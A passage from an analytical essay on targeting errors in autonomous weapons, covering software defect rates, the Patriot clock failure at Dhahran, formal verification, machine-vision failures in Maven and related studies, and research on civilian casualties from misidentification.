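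A large number of bugs found in testing is also ambiguous, because it can be a sign of good testing or of bad code. In the Ericsson system, almost all the faults that testers found were in modules that then had almost no faults in operation. Fenton and Neil suggest that testers had examined those modules thoroughly and removed their faults, while other modules looked clean because nobody had tested them properly. They had no data on testing effort to check this. In both replications of Fenton and Ohlsson's study, however, the modules with the most faults before release tended to have the most afterwards too.

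When a system searches for individual people, recognition errors are likely to cause many more wrong targets than bugs do. In the previous section's example, a basic classifier wrongly flagged 5% of 9,500 civilians, or 475 people. If bugs corrupted one case in 100,000, they would affect about one civilian in every ten such searches. Even at one case in 1,000, they would affect fewer than ten civilians per search, and not all of those would become targets. To cause as many wrong targets as the classifier, bugs would have to turn one civilian in 20 into a target, and testers would notice that almost immediately.

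Even rare defects can cause frequent failures when a military uses many copies of a program. If 1,000 copies run continuously, a defect that appears once in 5,000 years of running will appear in one of them every five years. With 3,000 such defects, the copies would have about 600 failures a year in total, though most of them would probably be harmless.

Failures from a bug can also arrive together, since every copy of a system is likely to share it. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider how much damage all the copies could do at once. He compares three weapons that could use the same software to recognise radars:

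- **HARM**, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar whose location the crew already knows or suspects.
- **Harpy**, the Israeli radar-hunting weapon, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours, but can destroy only one target.
- **An autonomous radar-hunting drone**, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, could carry several missiles and keep attacking until it ran out.

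If the same bug caused all three weapons to classify civilian radars as enemy ones, the HARM would have little opportunity to find a civilian radar, the Harpy would have much more, and the drone could destroy several in a single flight.

### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot missile battery there to protect the air base did not fire at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, traced the failure to how the Patriot's computer handled time.

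After the radar detected a possible Scud, the software used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it should appear next. The software then searched only a limited area of sky around that point, called the range gate. If the object was there, the software treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it.

The computer's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To use the time in its prediction, the software converted that count into seconds, which the computer could store with only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time was slightly off. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second counted.

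After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 seconds ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second, and GAO calculated how far the range gate would move from its proper position:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in seconds | Shift of the range gate in metres |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

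The Patriot would lose a Scud once the gate had shifted by half its width, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far.

The error would have mattered little in the use the Army designed the Patriot for. Crews in Europe would have moved it often and run it for only a few hours at each site, against Soviet aircraft that flew at less than half a Scud's speed. In Saudi Arabia, crews left it running in one place. The defect had always been in the program, but it led to a failure when crews used the system differently.

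People also had several chances to prevent the disaster. On 11 February the American project office received data from Israeli Patriot crews showing that the gate shifted by 20% in eight hours. Officials did not work out when the system would completely stop tracking, because they assumed that nobody ran it for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. Five days later they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. Switching the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

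Dhahran is strong evidence that a small bug can kill, but the Patriot failed to attack a real threat, which is a different error from attacking a protected person. The Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003 had different causes. A timing bug could still produce a wrong target in another system. If a drone flying at 50 metres a second matched its pictures to positions that were 0.34 seconds out of date, it would place everything it saw about 17 metres from its true location, which could be enough to pick out the wrong house in a village.

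### Code with almost no defects

Some programs have far fewer bugs than the usual rates predict. According to Scharre, NASA reduced the number of errors in the Space Shuttle's software to zero, although even the rigorous rate predicts between 50 and 250 in a program of that size. This count can include only the errors that people have discovered. NASA achieved the result with teams of engineers and a very labour-intensive process. Scharre considers the Shuttle an exception because he thinks the same process would be unfeasible for programs with many millions of lines.

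Formal verification goes further than careful testing. Engineers write a mathematical specification of what a program should do and prove that the code meets it for every possible input. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel, which is the core part of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched their specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and a computer checked every step. It depended on several assumptions, including that the processor worked as its manual described.

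A proof of this kind rules out whole classes of bugs, but it guarantees only that the program meets its specification, which may itself be wrong. The Patriot's programmers could have proved that their code converted time with 24 binary digits, as intended. They would have caught the problem only if somebody had also specified how accurate the range gate had to be after 100 hours.

Littlewood suggests applying such methods to a large system by confining its safety-critical functions to a small, tightly controlled kernel. In a weapon, a few thousand lines of verified code could control the firing circuit. The code would block firing unless the aim point was inside an approved area, a valid authorisation had arrived, and the software had compared the coordinates with the current no-strike list. Bugs in the remaining millions of lines could still send the kernel false information but could not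 bypass its checks.

That would prevent some failures, such as an attack on a listed hospital because a display program crashed. It would not protect a clinic missing from the list, or a farmer inside the approved area whom the system has mistaken for a fighter. Sharkey's objection about definitions also applies to proofs, because without a precise description of a civilian, engineers have no specification to prove the code against.

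### From the frame problem to hacking

The verified kernel works because it is small. Klincewicz (2015), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security*, argues that software for choosing targets can't be small. He is arguing against Ron Arkin, the roboticist who expects machines eventually to outperform soldiers. Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", a part of the software that would permit an attack only if the evidence met conditions from the law of war and the rules for the mission. Klincewicz replies that the governor works only after something else has decided which evidence is relevant.

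The frame problem is the problem of deciding what is relevant. Klincewicz explains it with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett about a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out without considering that the bomb is on it too, and the bomb destroys the robot. The engineers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions. The bomb goes off while this robot is still proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot has instructions to ignore whatever is irrelevant, and it spends all its time identifying irrelevant facts.

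A weapon in a town would face the same difficulty with far more facts. If it acted without considering enough of them, it would be rash, and if it tried to consider them all, it would never act. It would also have to connect the symbols in its program to things in the world, so that "civilian" referred to actual civilians. Klincewicz calls this the representation problem. He then builds the rest of his argument in steps:

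1. A weapon that obeys the law of war must solve both problems, at least approximately.
2. No simple algorithm will do that, so the software will be enormously complex.
3. Complex software has more bugs.
4. Bugs create vulnerabilities that hackers can exploit.
5. Enemies will therefore hijack the weapons, and the harm will outweigh the benefit of replacing soldiers who disobey the law.

Klincewicz's examples of harmful bugs are those in the Patriot's clock, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which was involved in fatal accidents, and the Ariane 5 rocket, which exploded because engineers had reused old code. He concedes that testers would find and remove many such bugs with time, and that the rest might be rare enough to be an acceptable risk. He is more worried about people who exploit bugs deliberately.

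Adams's figures are less reassuring when attacks are deliberate. A bug that one case in a billion would trigger is nearly harmless if cases arrive at random, but a hacker who knows about it can produce that case whenever he likes. Klincewicz's example is the buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has reserved space for. If the excess lands where the computer looks for instructions, an attacker can hide commands in it.

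The later steps in Klincewicz's argument are more doubtful. He accepts that cutting the weapon's communications could make hijacking difficult if not impossible. He objects that such a weapon would be useful mainly in predictable places, such as a desert or the open sea, and that nobody could intervene once it was on its way. These are serious drawbacks, but they don't support his conclusion that hijacking is inevitable.

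Verified code also protects systems better than Klincewicz allows. In a US military research programme during the 2010s, engineers installed the verified kernel seL4 on an uncrewed Boeing helicopter. Professional hackers started with control of one untrusted part of its software but could not get into the rest. A complex system can have bugs almost everywhere and still be hard to take over if a small, correct part keeps the others separate. Klincewicz says that his comparison between hacked weapons and disobedient soldiers relies on an assumption about the size of the risks and needs a more rigorous defence.

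The step from relevance to complex software is the part of Klincewicz's argument that has held up least well. In a note, he says that he does not explicitly consider solutions involving machine learning. He imagined a program with many search procedures, each for a different kind of situation, such as a hostage crisis or a fight in dense forest. Current models work without these procedures. If given Dennett's room example, they would identify the bomb on the wagon. They can still miss something important, but developers have not addressed this by writing millions of lines of code by hand.

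### Why line counts miss trained models

A trained model can contain billions of numbers, called weights. The program that combines them with the input, mainly by repeated multiplication and addition, may be only a few thousand lines long. At 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines, a 3,000-line program would have 45 to 150 errors. That estimate would be the same whether the weights came from excellent training data or from pictures with random labels, so it doesn't measure how well the model recognises people.

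Adding a billion weights to a model adds no lines to the program, and larger networks with more training data have generally made fewer recognition errors than smaller ones. Errors may therefore fall as models grow, which is the opposite of the link the critics draw between size and error.

A model can label a hoe as a rifle even when the camera code, the arithmetic and the program that reads the weights are all correct. The training images may have contained many rifles and few farm tools, or analysts may have labelled some tools as weapons. Scharre describes an experiment with networks that generally identified objects about as well as people did. When shown patterns that looked to people like static or wavy lines, the networks identified them as animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Programmers could not fix this by deleting a faulty line, because nobody had written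 an instruction that produced those answers.

The effect of correcting such an error is therefore harder to predict than the effect of correcting the Patriot's clock. Engineers at the Patriot project office could identify the calculation that lost precision, change it and predict the result. To correct the model, engineers would typically retrain it with more pictures of men with hoes, which changes many weights at once. Suppose the new version labels 2% of men with hoes as armed, down from 8%, but 4% of men with fishing rods, up from 1%. It would be safer in farming country but might be worse on the coast. The engineers would have to test it again on everything they cared about, including cases that the old version had handled well.

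Fixing ordinary software carries some of the same risk. Littlewood observes that programmers commonly introduce new faults when they try to fix old ones. But programmers can read the lines they changed and trace which other parts of the program use them, while nobody can yet do this very reliably with a model's weights.

Engineers can also put hand-written rules around a model, for example by ignoring the label "armed" for anyone in a field during the harvest. This would spare some farmers, but it would also miss fighters who walk through fields. It would also bring back the problem Klincewicz described, because somebody would have to think of every such situation in advance.

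The premise about bugs is mostly true of the code around a trained model but has little bearing on the model itself, for which a standard such as 0.1 errors per 1,000 lines would be meaningless. The useful measures are how often the model wrongly flags protected people, and in which conditions.

### AI that writes and checks code

Programmers now leave much of their work to AI, which can lead to more code and more bugs. In 2025 the security company Veracode gave coding tasks to more than 100 language models, and about 45% of the results contained a security flaw. Those models are now out of date, and the tasks were meant to expose security flaws, so the figure can't be compared with McConnell's defect density. But it shows that code can work and still be easy to attack, which is the kind of defect that worries Klincewicz.

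An old way to make software safer is to have several teams write the same program independently and use the majority answer. A bug in one version would do no harm if the others were right. Littlewood reports that this helped less than hoped in experiments with human programmers, because the versions did not fail independently. Coding agents can easily produce dozens of versions, but copies of one model share the same training data and may well get a difficult requirement wrong in the same way.

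AI is also good at finding bugs. In August 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of a contest for automatic systems that find and repair security flaws. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source software and gave the systems about 54 million lines to examine. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. This weakens Scharre's objection that the Shuttle's methods need too much human labour for programs with millions of lines, although finding many flaws is still far from finding all of them.

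Proofs are also becoming easier to produce. The vericoding benchmark, published in 2025, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% of a different set of tasks in Lean, which automates less. Current models are considerably stronger than the ones tested. Nobody has to trust the model that writes a proof, because a small separate program checks each step. People still have to make sure that the specification describes what they want.

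On balance, these developments weaken the critics' premise about bugs. A military that uses such tools before it fields a system can remove more defects and verify more of the code than it could a few years ago. The tools help much less with recognition errors, because software that is proven to run a model correctly will still produce wrong targets if the model mistakes a farmer for a combatant. Attackers can also use the tools, for example to search a captured drone's software for flaws.

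After a bug is found, the correction also has to reach the systems in use. The correction for the Patriot's clock already existed when the Scud struck Dhahran, but it had not arrived because the Army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime.

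## How does machine vision fail in battlefield conditions?

A vision model learns which patterns of pixels went with which labels in its training images. Even without a bug, it can make recognition errors in war because a scene may be unlike any of those images. Distance, smoke or a camouflage net may also hide the detail needed to label the scene correctly. The model's confidence score should be low enough to alert people in these cases, but it often isn't.

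### New terrain, new season, new angle

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. Suppose nearly everyone in the training images is walking on pale, dusty ground. A dark upright shape on a pale background is then an excellent sign of a person, so the model learns to rely on it. If one of those people walks in front of a dark forest, that pattern is gone and the model's detection score falls, although a human observer would still recognise the person at once.

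Maven, the American military's targeting system, began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of a book about Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that early models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle. The software's early mistakes also included labelling clouds as flying school buses and later, in Afghanistan, trees as people. In Ukraine it struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

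The best-known figures on Maven's accuracy come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *NYT* (York, 2024), a Kyiv Independent article on press coverage of Maven, reports that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven managed about 60%, and only 30% in snow. Military Times, drawing on the same Bloomberg report, applies the figures to objects in general and puts Maven's rate below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither article reports how well the soldiers did in snow, or how often Maven mistook something else for a tank.

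In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) say that the models available in February 2022 were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks. The American team gathered new satellite images and pressed technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight.

Later official statements focus more on speed than on accuracy. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the American government, runs part of Maven. Its director, Whitworth (2025), said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that nothing in targeting was more vital than distinguishing combatants from non-combatants. He then measured the year's progress by latency, the delay before a model returns its answer, which had improved by 80%. Manson's book gives a figure for errors. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing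 ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its arrival in Ukraine. Over 100 square kilometres, that would leave people with 1,000 false detections to dismiss.

A change of viewing angle can reduce accuracy as much as a change of scenery. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the program first performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It was then tested on data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. A missile's outline and shadows look different from that angle, and the program was right only about 25% of the time.

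The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test cannot show how much each contributed to the program's mistakes. Defense One did not report how many images the program examined, or whether the mistakes were mostly missed missiles or false alarms. The result is weak evidence of how accurate today's systems are, but it is a clear example of how badly a model can do when its images change in a few ways at once.

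### False confidence

Simpson was more worried about the program's overconfidence. It was right 25% of the time but reported about 90% confidence. Its answers would have passed a 90% cut-off for attacking, even though three in four were wrong.

Part of the explanation is the way a typical classifier produces its scores. It computes a raw number for each label it knows, and a formula converts these numbers into shares that add up to 100%. If the raw numbers are a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, the score for the first label is

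e^a₁ / (e^a₁ + e^a₂ + e^a₃ + …)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose a model knows only the labels "tank", "artillery" and "army truck", and the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. The harvester's bulk and its long unloading pipe might produce raw numbers of 4 for tank, 1 for artillery and 0 for truck. The formula turns these into a score of about 94% for tank. The model cannot answer "none of these", so the 94% means only that the harvester looks more like a tank than like the other two.

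Training usually keeps pushing the score for the correct label towards 100% even after the model classifies every training image correctly, so its scores on new images tend to be too high.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can also mislead by giving plausible explanations for wrong answers. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models simulated images of desert terrain with artificial rain added. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled one tank as a boat, citing a curved hull, a dark silhouette and the surrounding water. An officer who read that explanation without seeing the image would probably have found it convincing.

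### Too few pixels

At long range, an image may contain very little for a machine to recognise. Whitworth said in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that a traveller's face fills about 80% of the camera's view at an automatic passport gate, while the objects his agency looks for fill about 0.02% of a satellite image. In an image of one million pixels, such an object would cover 200 pixels, a square about 14 pixels across.

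Ranasinghe and colleagues used photographs of eight classes of military vehicle to measure the effect of distance. A detector first cut each vehicle out of the image. A vision-language model then described the vehicle's features and chose a label from a list.

| Model | 1 km | 2 km | 3–5 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 73% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 66% | 31% |
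| CogVLM | 68% | 58% | 21% |

GPT-4o's accuracy barely changed between one and two kilometres, then halved at longer range. That may be because wheels, hatches and gun barrels stay visible up to a certain distance and then shrink to less than a pixel. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. Their successors are considerably stronger, but no model can identify details that the camera did not resolve.

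Range has also improved in practice. According to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recognition software on board drones used to work at 300 metres and now works at about one kilometre on average in combat, and at up to two kilometres in the best conditions.

Those distances would be much shorter for people. A truck seen from the side covers about 20 square metres and a standing man less than one, so at the same distance the man takes up roughly a twentieth as many pixels. Because the number of pixels on an object falls with the square of the distance, a camera with the same lens would have to be four or five times closer to the man to put as many pixels on him. If it could see the truck from a kilometre away, it would have to be about 200 metres from the man to see him in the same detail.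 It would have to be closer still to show what he is holding.

### Smoke, rain, snow and blur

Smoke and fog scatter light, which reduces the contrast between an object and its background. Falling rain and snow add streaks and specks that the model may detect as edges. A tree or a wall can hide the turret that distinguishes a tank from a bulldozer. Movement while the shutter is open blurs the picture. For example, a truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 15 centimetres during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres of the scene, the truck's edges spread across three pixels. Dim light requires a longer exposure, so the blur gets worse at dusk.

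*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research institute TNO, tested a classifier trained to tell 93 breeds of dog apart. The classifier was right about 90% of the time on clean test images. Accuracy fell to 38% when each image was damaged with motion blur, artificial snow, artificial rain, a blacked-out slice or a set of black bars, at strengths from 20% to 80%. The 38% is an average over all five kinds of damage, so it doesn't show which did the most harm.

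Rain did much less harm in the test by Ranasinghe and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell by seven percentage points and Gemini's by less than two, while GPT-4o's rose by two. The rain may have degraded the images less than the damage in the Dutch test did. The distinctions were also coarser, since a tank and a tractor are easier to tell apart than two breeds of terrier.

Snow on the ground is a different problem from snow in the air. In the Dutch test, the classifier correctly identified 94% of the dogs in undamaged pictures taken in snow, slightly above its average. Pictures of dogs in snow are common on the internet, so the training images probably included many of them. Maven's low score in snow may therefore have been due as much to a lack of training images taken in snow as to the snow itself.

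### The three videos from Ukraine

Alblas and colleagues also tested a classifier on real war footage. They cut 289 images of military vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine and labelled each vehicle by its function, such as armoured personnel carrier, truck or self-propelled artillery. The classifier was a general model that matches images with text, with no special training for this task. It correctly classified 81% of the vehicles in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third. Its accuracy across all the images was about 78%, so the overall figure alone would not reveal that it misclassified more than half the vehicles in the second video.

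The researchers wanted to find such weak spots automatically, because engineers currently have to look through a model's mistakes by hand for a pattern. Their method has five steps:

1. Run the classifier on the test images and record which answers are right.
2. Use a second model to convert each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers.
3. Subtract the average for each class of object, so that what remains mostly describes the surroundings.
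4. Group the images whose remaining numbers are similar.
5. Give ten images from each group to a language model and ask for five words on what they have in common.

The method worked fairly well on the undamaged dog pictures. It found one group of 14 pictures, which the language model described as blurred or low-resolution with cluttered backgrounds, where accuracy was only 71%. But more than half of the pictures didn't fit into any group. On the damaged pictures, the method grouped rain with snow and blur with blacked-out slices, and it put pictures with black bars in a group almost of their own.

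The groups formed from the Ukrainian footage mostly matched the three videos the images came from, which engineers could have learned from the file names. One group of 57 images came almost entirely from the second video, and the classifier got only 44% of them right. The obvious cause was poor image quality, but the language model generated the words silhouette, colour, angle, background and lighting. An engineer would have learned that the classifier did badly on this group, but not why. When the researchers combined this footage with two other sets of military images, most groups again contained images from just one set.

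Alblas and colleagues suspect two causes. Military vehicles are rare in the data used to train the second model to compare images, and they tend to appear against the same few backgrounds, so the model cannot easily separate the vehicle from its surroundings. The researchers conclude that the method could speed up checks of military classifiers in future but cannot yet replace people.

The three accuracy figures are also easy to misread as rates of wrongful attack. If the classifier calls a self-propelled gun a personnel carrier, that counts as an error, although both are lawful targets. All of the vehicles in the test were military, so it could not measure how often the classifier would mistake a bus for an army truck.

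### Camouflage and deception

Machine vision can fail by accident, but an enemy also tries to make it fail. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. He considers it effective in large offensives, when vehicles are in the open.

CSIS is more optimistic and reports that AI software can counter decoys and camouflage that would deceive the human eye. Both accounts may be right, because software can detect the types of nets and dummies in its training images until the enemy changes the design. CSIS adds that the models need continuous data from the field as the enemy gets better at evading detection.

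Camouflage mostly causes false negatives, in which the system misses a military target but does not directly endanger civilians. Civilians are in more danger when fighters use ordinary vans or clothes. For example, if a model misses armed groups who travel in white vans, engineers might retrain it with pictures of those vans labelled as military. The new version will detect more fighters, but it will also flag more civilians who drive white vans, such as plumbers.

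An enemy could also tamper with the training data. Developers of military software often have too few images of their own, so they rely on public images and on models that others have trained. In *AutoDetect*, another TNO study, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tested whether altered training images could teach a detector of military vehicles to make mistakes when a particular visual pattern appeared. The attack worked only when they altered a substantial portion of the training images, so they question how practical it would be. Their dataset was small, and they say that judging the risk properly would require much larger ones.

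### Objects in the hand

To tell whether a person is armed, a model often has to identify an object a few centimetres wide. A rifle is about a metre long and perhaps five centimetres thick. If each pixel covers five centimetres, the rifle appears as a line 20 pixels long and one pixel wide, and so does the handle of a hoe. At twice the distance, the line is ten pixels long and half a pixel wide. The model then relies mostly on the person's posture and surroundings, and can easily mistake a hoe for a rifle.

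Mistakes of this kind happen at close range too. In October 2025 an AI system that monitored security cameras for guns raised an alarm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Police pointed guns at an unarmed 16-year-old student and handcuffed him. The system had reacted to an empty crisp packet, which he said he had been holding in both hands with one finger out. The school district's security staff had already reviewed the images and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and asked the school's police officer for help. Omnilert, the company that makes the system, acknowledged the false alarm but said the process had worked as intended, because the software is meant to flag possible guns for people to check quickly.

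The camera at the school was far closer than a military drone usually is, and nobody was trying to deceive it. Almost everyone in view was unarmed, so even a very low error rate would make most of the system's alarms false. A single case cannot show how often the system is wrong, and a count of its alarms would be more informative. But in this case the software did classify an unarmed person as armed, and people acted on that classification.

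### What the public tests leave out

Most public tests of machine vision for military use are about vehicles, ships and buildings. Those by Alblas et al. and Ranasinghe et al. test whether a system can identify the type of vehicle in a picture. Gun detectors for security cameras are more relevant to telling who is armed, but they generally work with people near a fixed camera. To test whether a system recognises surrender, researchers would need footage from a drone's height of people raising their hands, dropping weapons or waving cloth, as well as people doing similar things for other reasons, such as waving to a friend or reaching up to a shelf. Tests for recognising the wounded would likewise need footage of people lying still for different reasons.

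Militaries may have secretly tested how well targeting systems judge a person's status. Without published results, outsiders can't know how often a current system mistakes an unarmed person for an armed one or misses a surrender. Good results on tanks don't answer this, because a person's status is much harder to recognise than a vehicle. Neither critics nor defenders of these systems can therefore cite a measured error rate for the judgement that matters most.

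This also explains how Pierson (2026), in *Sensing the Threat*, can call computer vision a mature technology that American agencies are too slow to adopt. Pierson, a former director for analysis at Whitworth's agency, means detecting changes in a landscape and tracking vehicles, ships and other objects over time. Pierson says that identifying objects well enough for targeting is harder. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone choosing targets may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two similar Russian designs. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used T-72s.

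### More and better data

Fine distinctions require many labelled examples, which militaries have trouble getting. Anyone can photograph pedestrians and streetlights from every angle, as the Defense One article points out, but few people can photograph Chinese or Russian missiles that way. Maven's developers might need 10,000 accurately labelled images for a single algorithm. When they tried to build one for hunting submarines, they found that the hard drives on the navy's patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

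Pierson reports that classification rules add to the shortage by routinely keeping developers from the images they need to retrain a model. Approval procedures then prevent changes to the model, although the enemy keeps modifying its equipment.

Training on suitable examples, when they are available, can help a great deal. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) asked models to explain satellite images, and counted a missile site as found if the answer used a word such as "military" or "missile". GPT-4o found 32% of the 203 images of missile sites. A very small open model found 19%, which rose to 48% after they trained it on 101 missile-site images and 200 civilian images, all with captions. It found 81% after they also trained it to reason step by step and rewarded it for correct answers, with two false alarms on 100 civilian images.

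Köksal and Alatan report 98% precision, but their figure is the share of civilian images that raised no alarm, which is specificity. If only one image in 1,000 showed a missile site, a 2% false alarm rate would make the great majority of alarms false. The civilian images came from in and around cities, while the missile sites were in secluded places. The model may have learned partly to tell remote land from towns, and it might do worse on a remote factory. Its known mistakes fit this concern. It missed sites under vegetation or camouflage, and it could mistake industrial buildings and circular fields for missile sites.

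The general models' low scores also need a caveat, because Köksal and Alatan filled the test mostly with images that another large model, Qwen2-VL, had failed to describe as military. The wording of the question mattered too. Qwen2-VL identified 101 of the researchers' 318 military images as military when asked to explain each image, and 245 when asked directly whether the image showed a military area. A direct question may also produce more false alarms, because it suggests an answer.

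After a result like Simpson's, developers can also fill the gaps with artificial images, for example by rendering a missile launcher from angles that nobody has photographed. But artificial images contain only the variation that their makers thought of, and the makers may not have thought of a tank that has lost its turret.

### Several sensors

A second kind of sensor can help when the first one fails for physical reasons. Radar works through cloud and smoke, and a heat camera works at night and can tell a truck with a warm engine from a wooden decoy. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he always looks for several overlapping sources before he considers an identification positive. He said his agency was running at least three tests of models that combine different types of data. He said the models would make identification faster and more complete, but gave no figure for the improvement.

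The benefit of adding a second sensor depends on how independent its errors are from the first's. Fog that blocks a camera's view hardly affects radar, so fog will seldom make both fail. But if a farmer has driven his own lorry to a place where an armed group parks, the camera and the radar will both correctly detect a lorry, and neither will show whose it is. Each sensor also needs its own training data. Ranasinghe and colleagues found that vision-language models clearly outperformed a standard detector on ordinary images but had a smaller advantage on thermal images, presumably because GPT-4o and similar models were trained mostly on ordinary photographs.

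### Abstaining

A system can withhold a classification when its confidence is low, and either leave the target alone or pass the image to a person. Suppose a classifier examines 1,000 vehicles, 800 in clear air and 200 in fog, and correctly classifies 95% of those in clear air and 50% of those in fog. It makes 40 mistakes in clear air and 100 in fog. If it withholds classifications in fog, it avoids 100 of its 140 mistakes and still classifies 80% of the vehicles.

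A classifier can make far fewer errors if it is allowed to decline difficult images. In 2017 Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, two Israeli computer scientists, tried this on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. Their classifier could keep its error rate to 2% by answering only about 60% of the time, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among its five best guesses.

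Abstaining when confidence is low works only if the model's confidence scores are lower when it is more likely to be wrong. The program in Simpson's test was about 90% confident while getting three answers in four wrong, so a rule to abstain below 80% confidence would have done little to help. Engineers can correct such scores by comparing them with the model's actual accuracy on a separate set of images and scaling them down. In 2017, researchers at Cornell University used a simple version of this method to reduce one image classifier's average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 17 percentage points to about one.

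But the correction relies on images like those the system will be used on. Researchers at Google found in 2019 that its benefit shrank as they distorted the test images more heavily. Averaging the answers of several separately trained models worked better, but did not solve the problem. If Simpson's engineers had corrected their program's scores using slanted views, where it performed well, the scores would probably have stayed too high for overhead views.

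Another safeguard ignores the score, measures how far a new image lies from the training data, and hands over to a person if the distance is too great. A reliable check would have rejected the overhead views of missiles. It would also have rejected many of Maven's images from the first winter in Ukraine, when the snow and the tanks were new to its models and the Ukrainians most needed targets.

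## How often do people get it wrong?

Soldiers correctly recognised tanks 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but nobody has published a comparable figure for how often soldiers mistake civilians for fighters. The closest substitute is research into why American military operations have killed civilians. It shows that people regularly misidentify targets, but gives only a rough idea of how often.

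### What causes civilian casualties

Much of this research is by Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, a non-profit organisation that studies military operations for the US government. In the first years of the war in Afghanistan, American commanders assumed that civilians died because they were near a real enemy target. Lewis's team checked this against operational records, and against press and civil society reports where these existed. In about half of the incidents, troops had attacked civilians after mistaking them for the enemy. A more precise bomb does not protect civilians in such cases, because they are the intended target. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) gives these mistakes as the reason the military's early measures to protect civilians failed.

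Two kinds of misidentification are misperception and misassociation. In a misperception, civilians look or behave like a threat. In a misassociation, correct information about an enemy is attached to the wrong person, for example when a drone crew loses a fighter's car in traffic and starts following someone else's. Better image recognition could prevent some misperceptions, but preventing misassociations depends more on tracking and record-keeping.

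CNA (2018) describes a misperception much like the sickle case Trabucco and Heller analyse. In May 2011, American soldiers in the Afghan province of Kunar saw four people who seemed to be digging and moving rocks on a ridge. The enemy had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, and had used a position near that ridge before. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers assumed they were men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The soldiers attacked, killing one girl and wounding four, all aged between 6 and 17. The girls had been cutting grass with sickles and were using their headscarves to carry it.

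The finding that misidentification causes half of the incidents is inexact. Lewis and Ilachinski draw on about 2,000 incidents from several wars, but the figure applies only to Afghanistan. CNA gives it as half of all casualties rather than half of incidents, and the two could differ considerably if some incidents killed many more people than others. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), which Lewis wrote for the American military's Joint Staff, notes that reliable counts for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war. The Department of Defense's *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2010), the field study behind much of this work, describes its data as "ranging from robust to mixed quality to nonexistent".

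Figures from the air campaign against Islamic State are much lower. *"Mistakes" in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examined more than 1,300 US military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria. Azmat Khan, a journalist, had obtained them by suing the Pentagon and had visited many of the sites for the New York Times.

| War | Cases counted | Share involving misidentification |
|---|---|---|
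| Afghanistan | Civilian harm by US forces, from military and other records | About half |
| Iraq and Syria, 2014–2018 | Reports that the US military judged credible | 4% |
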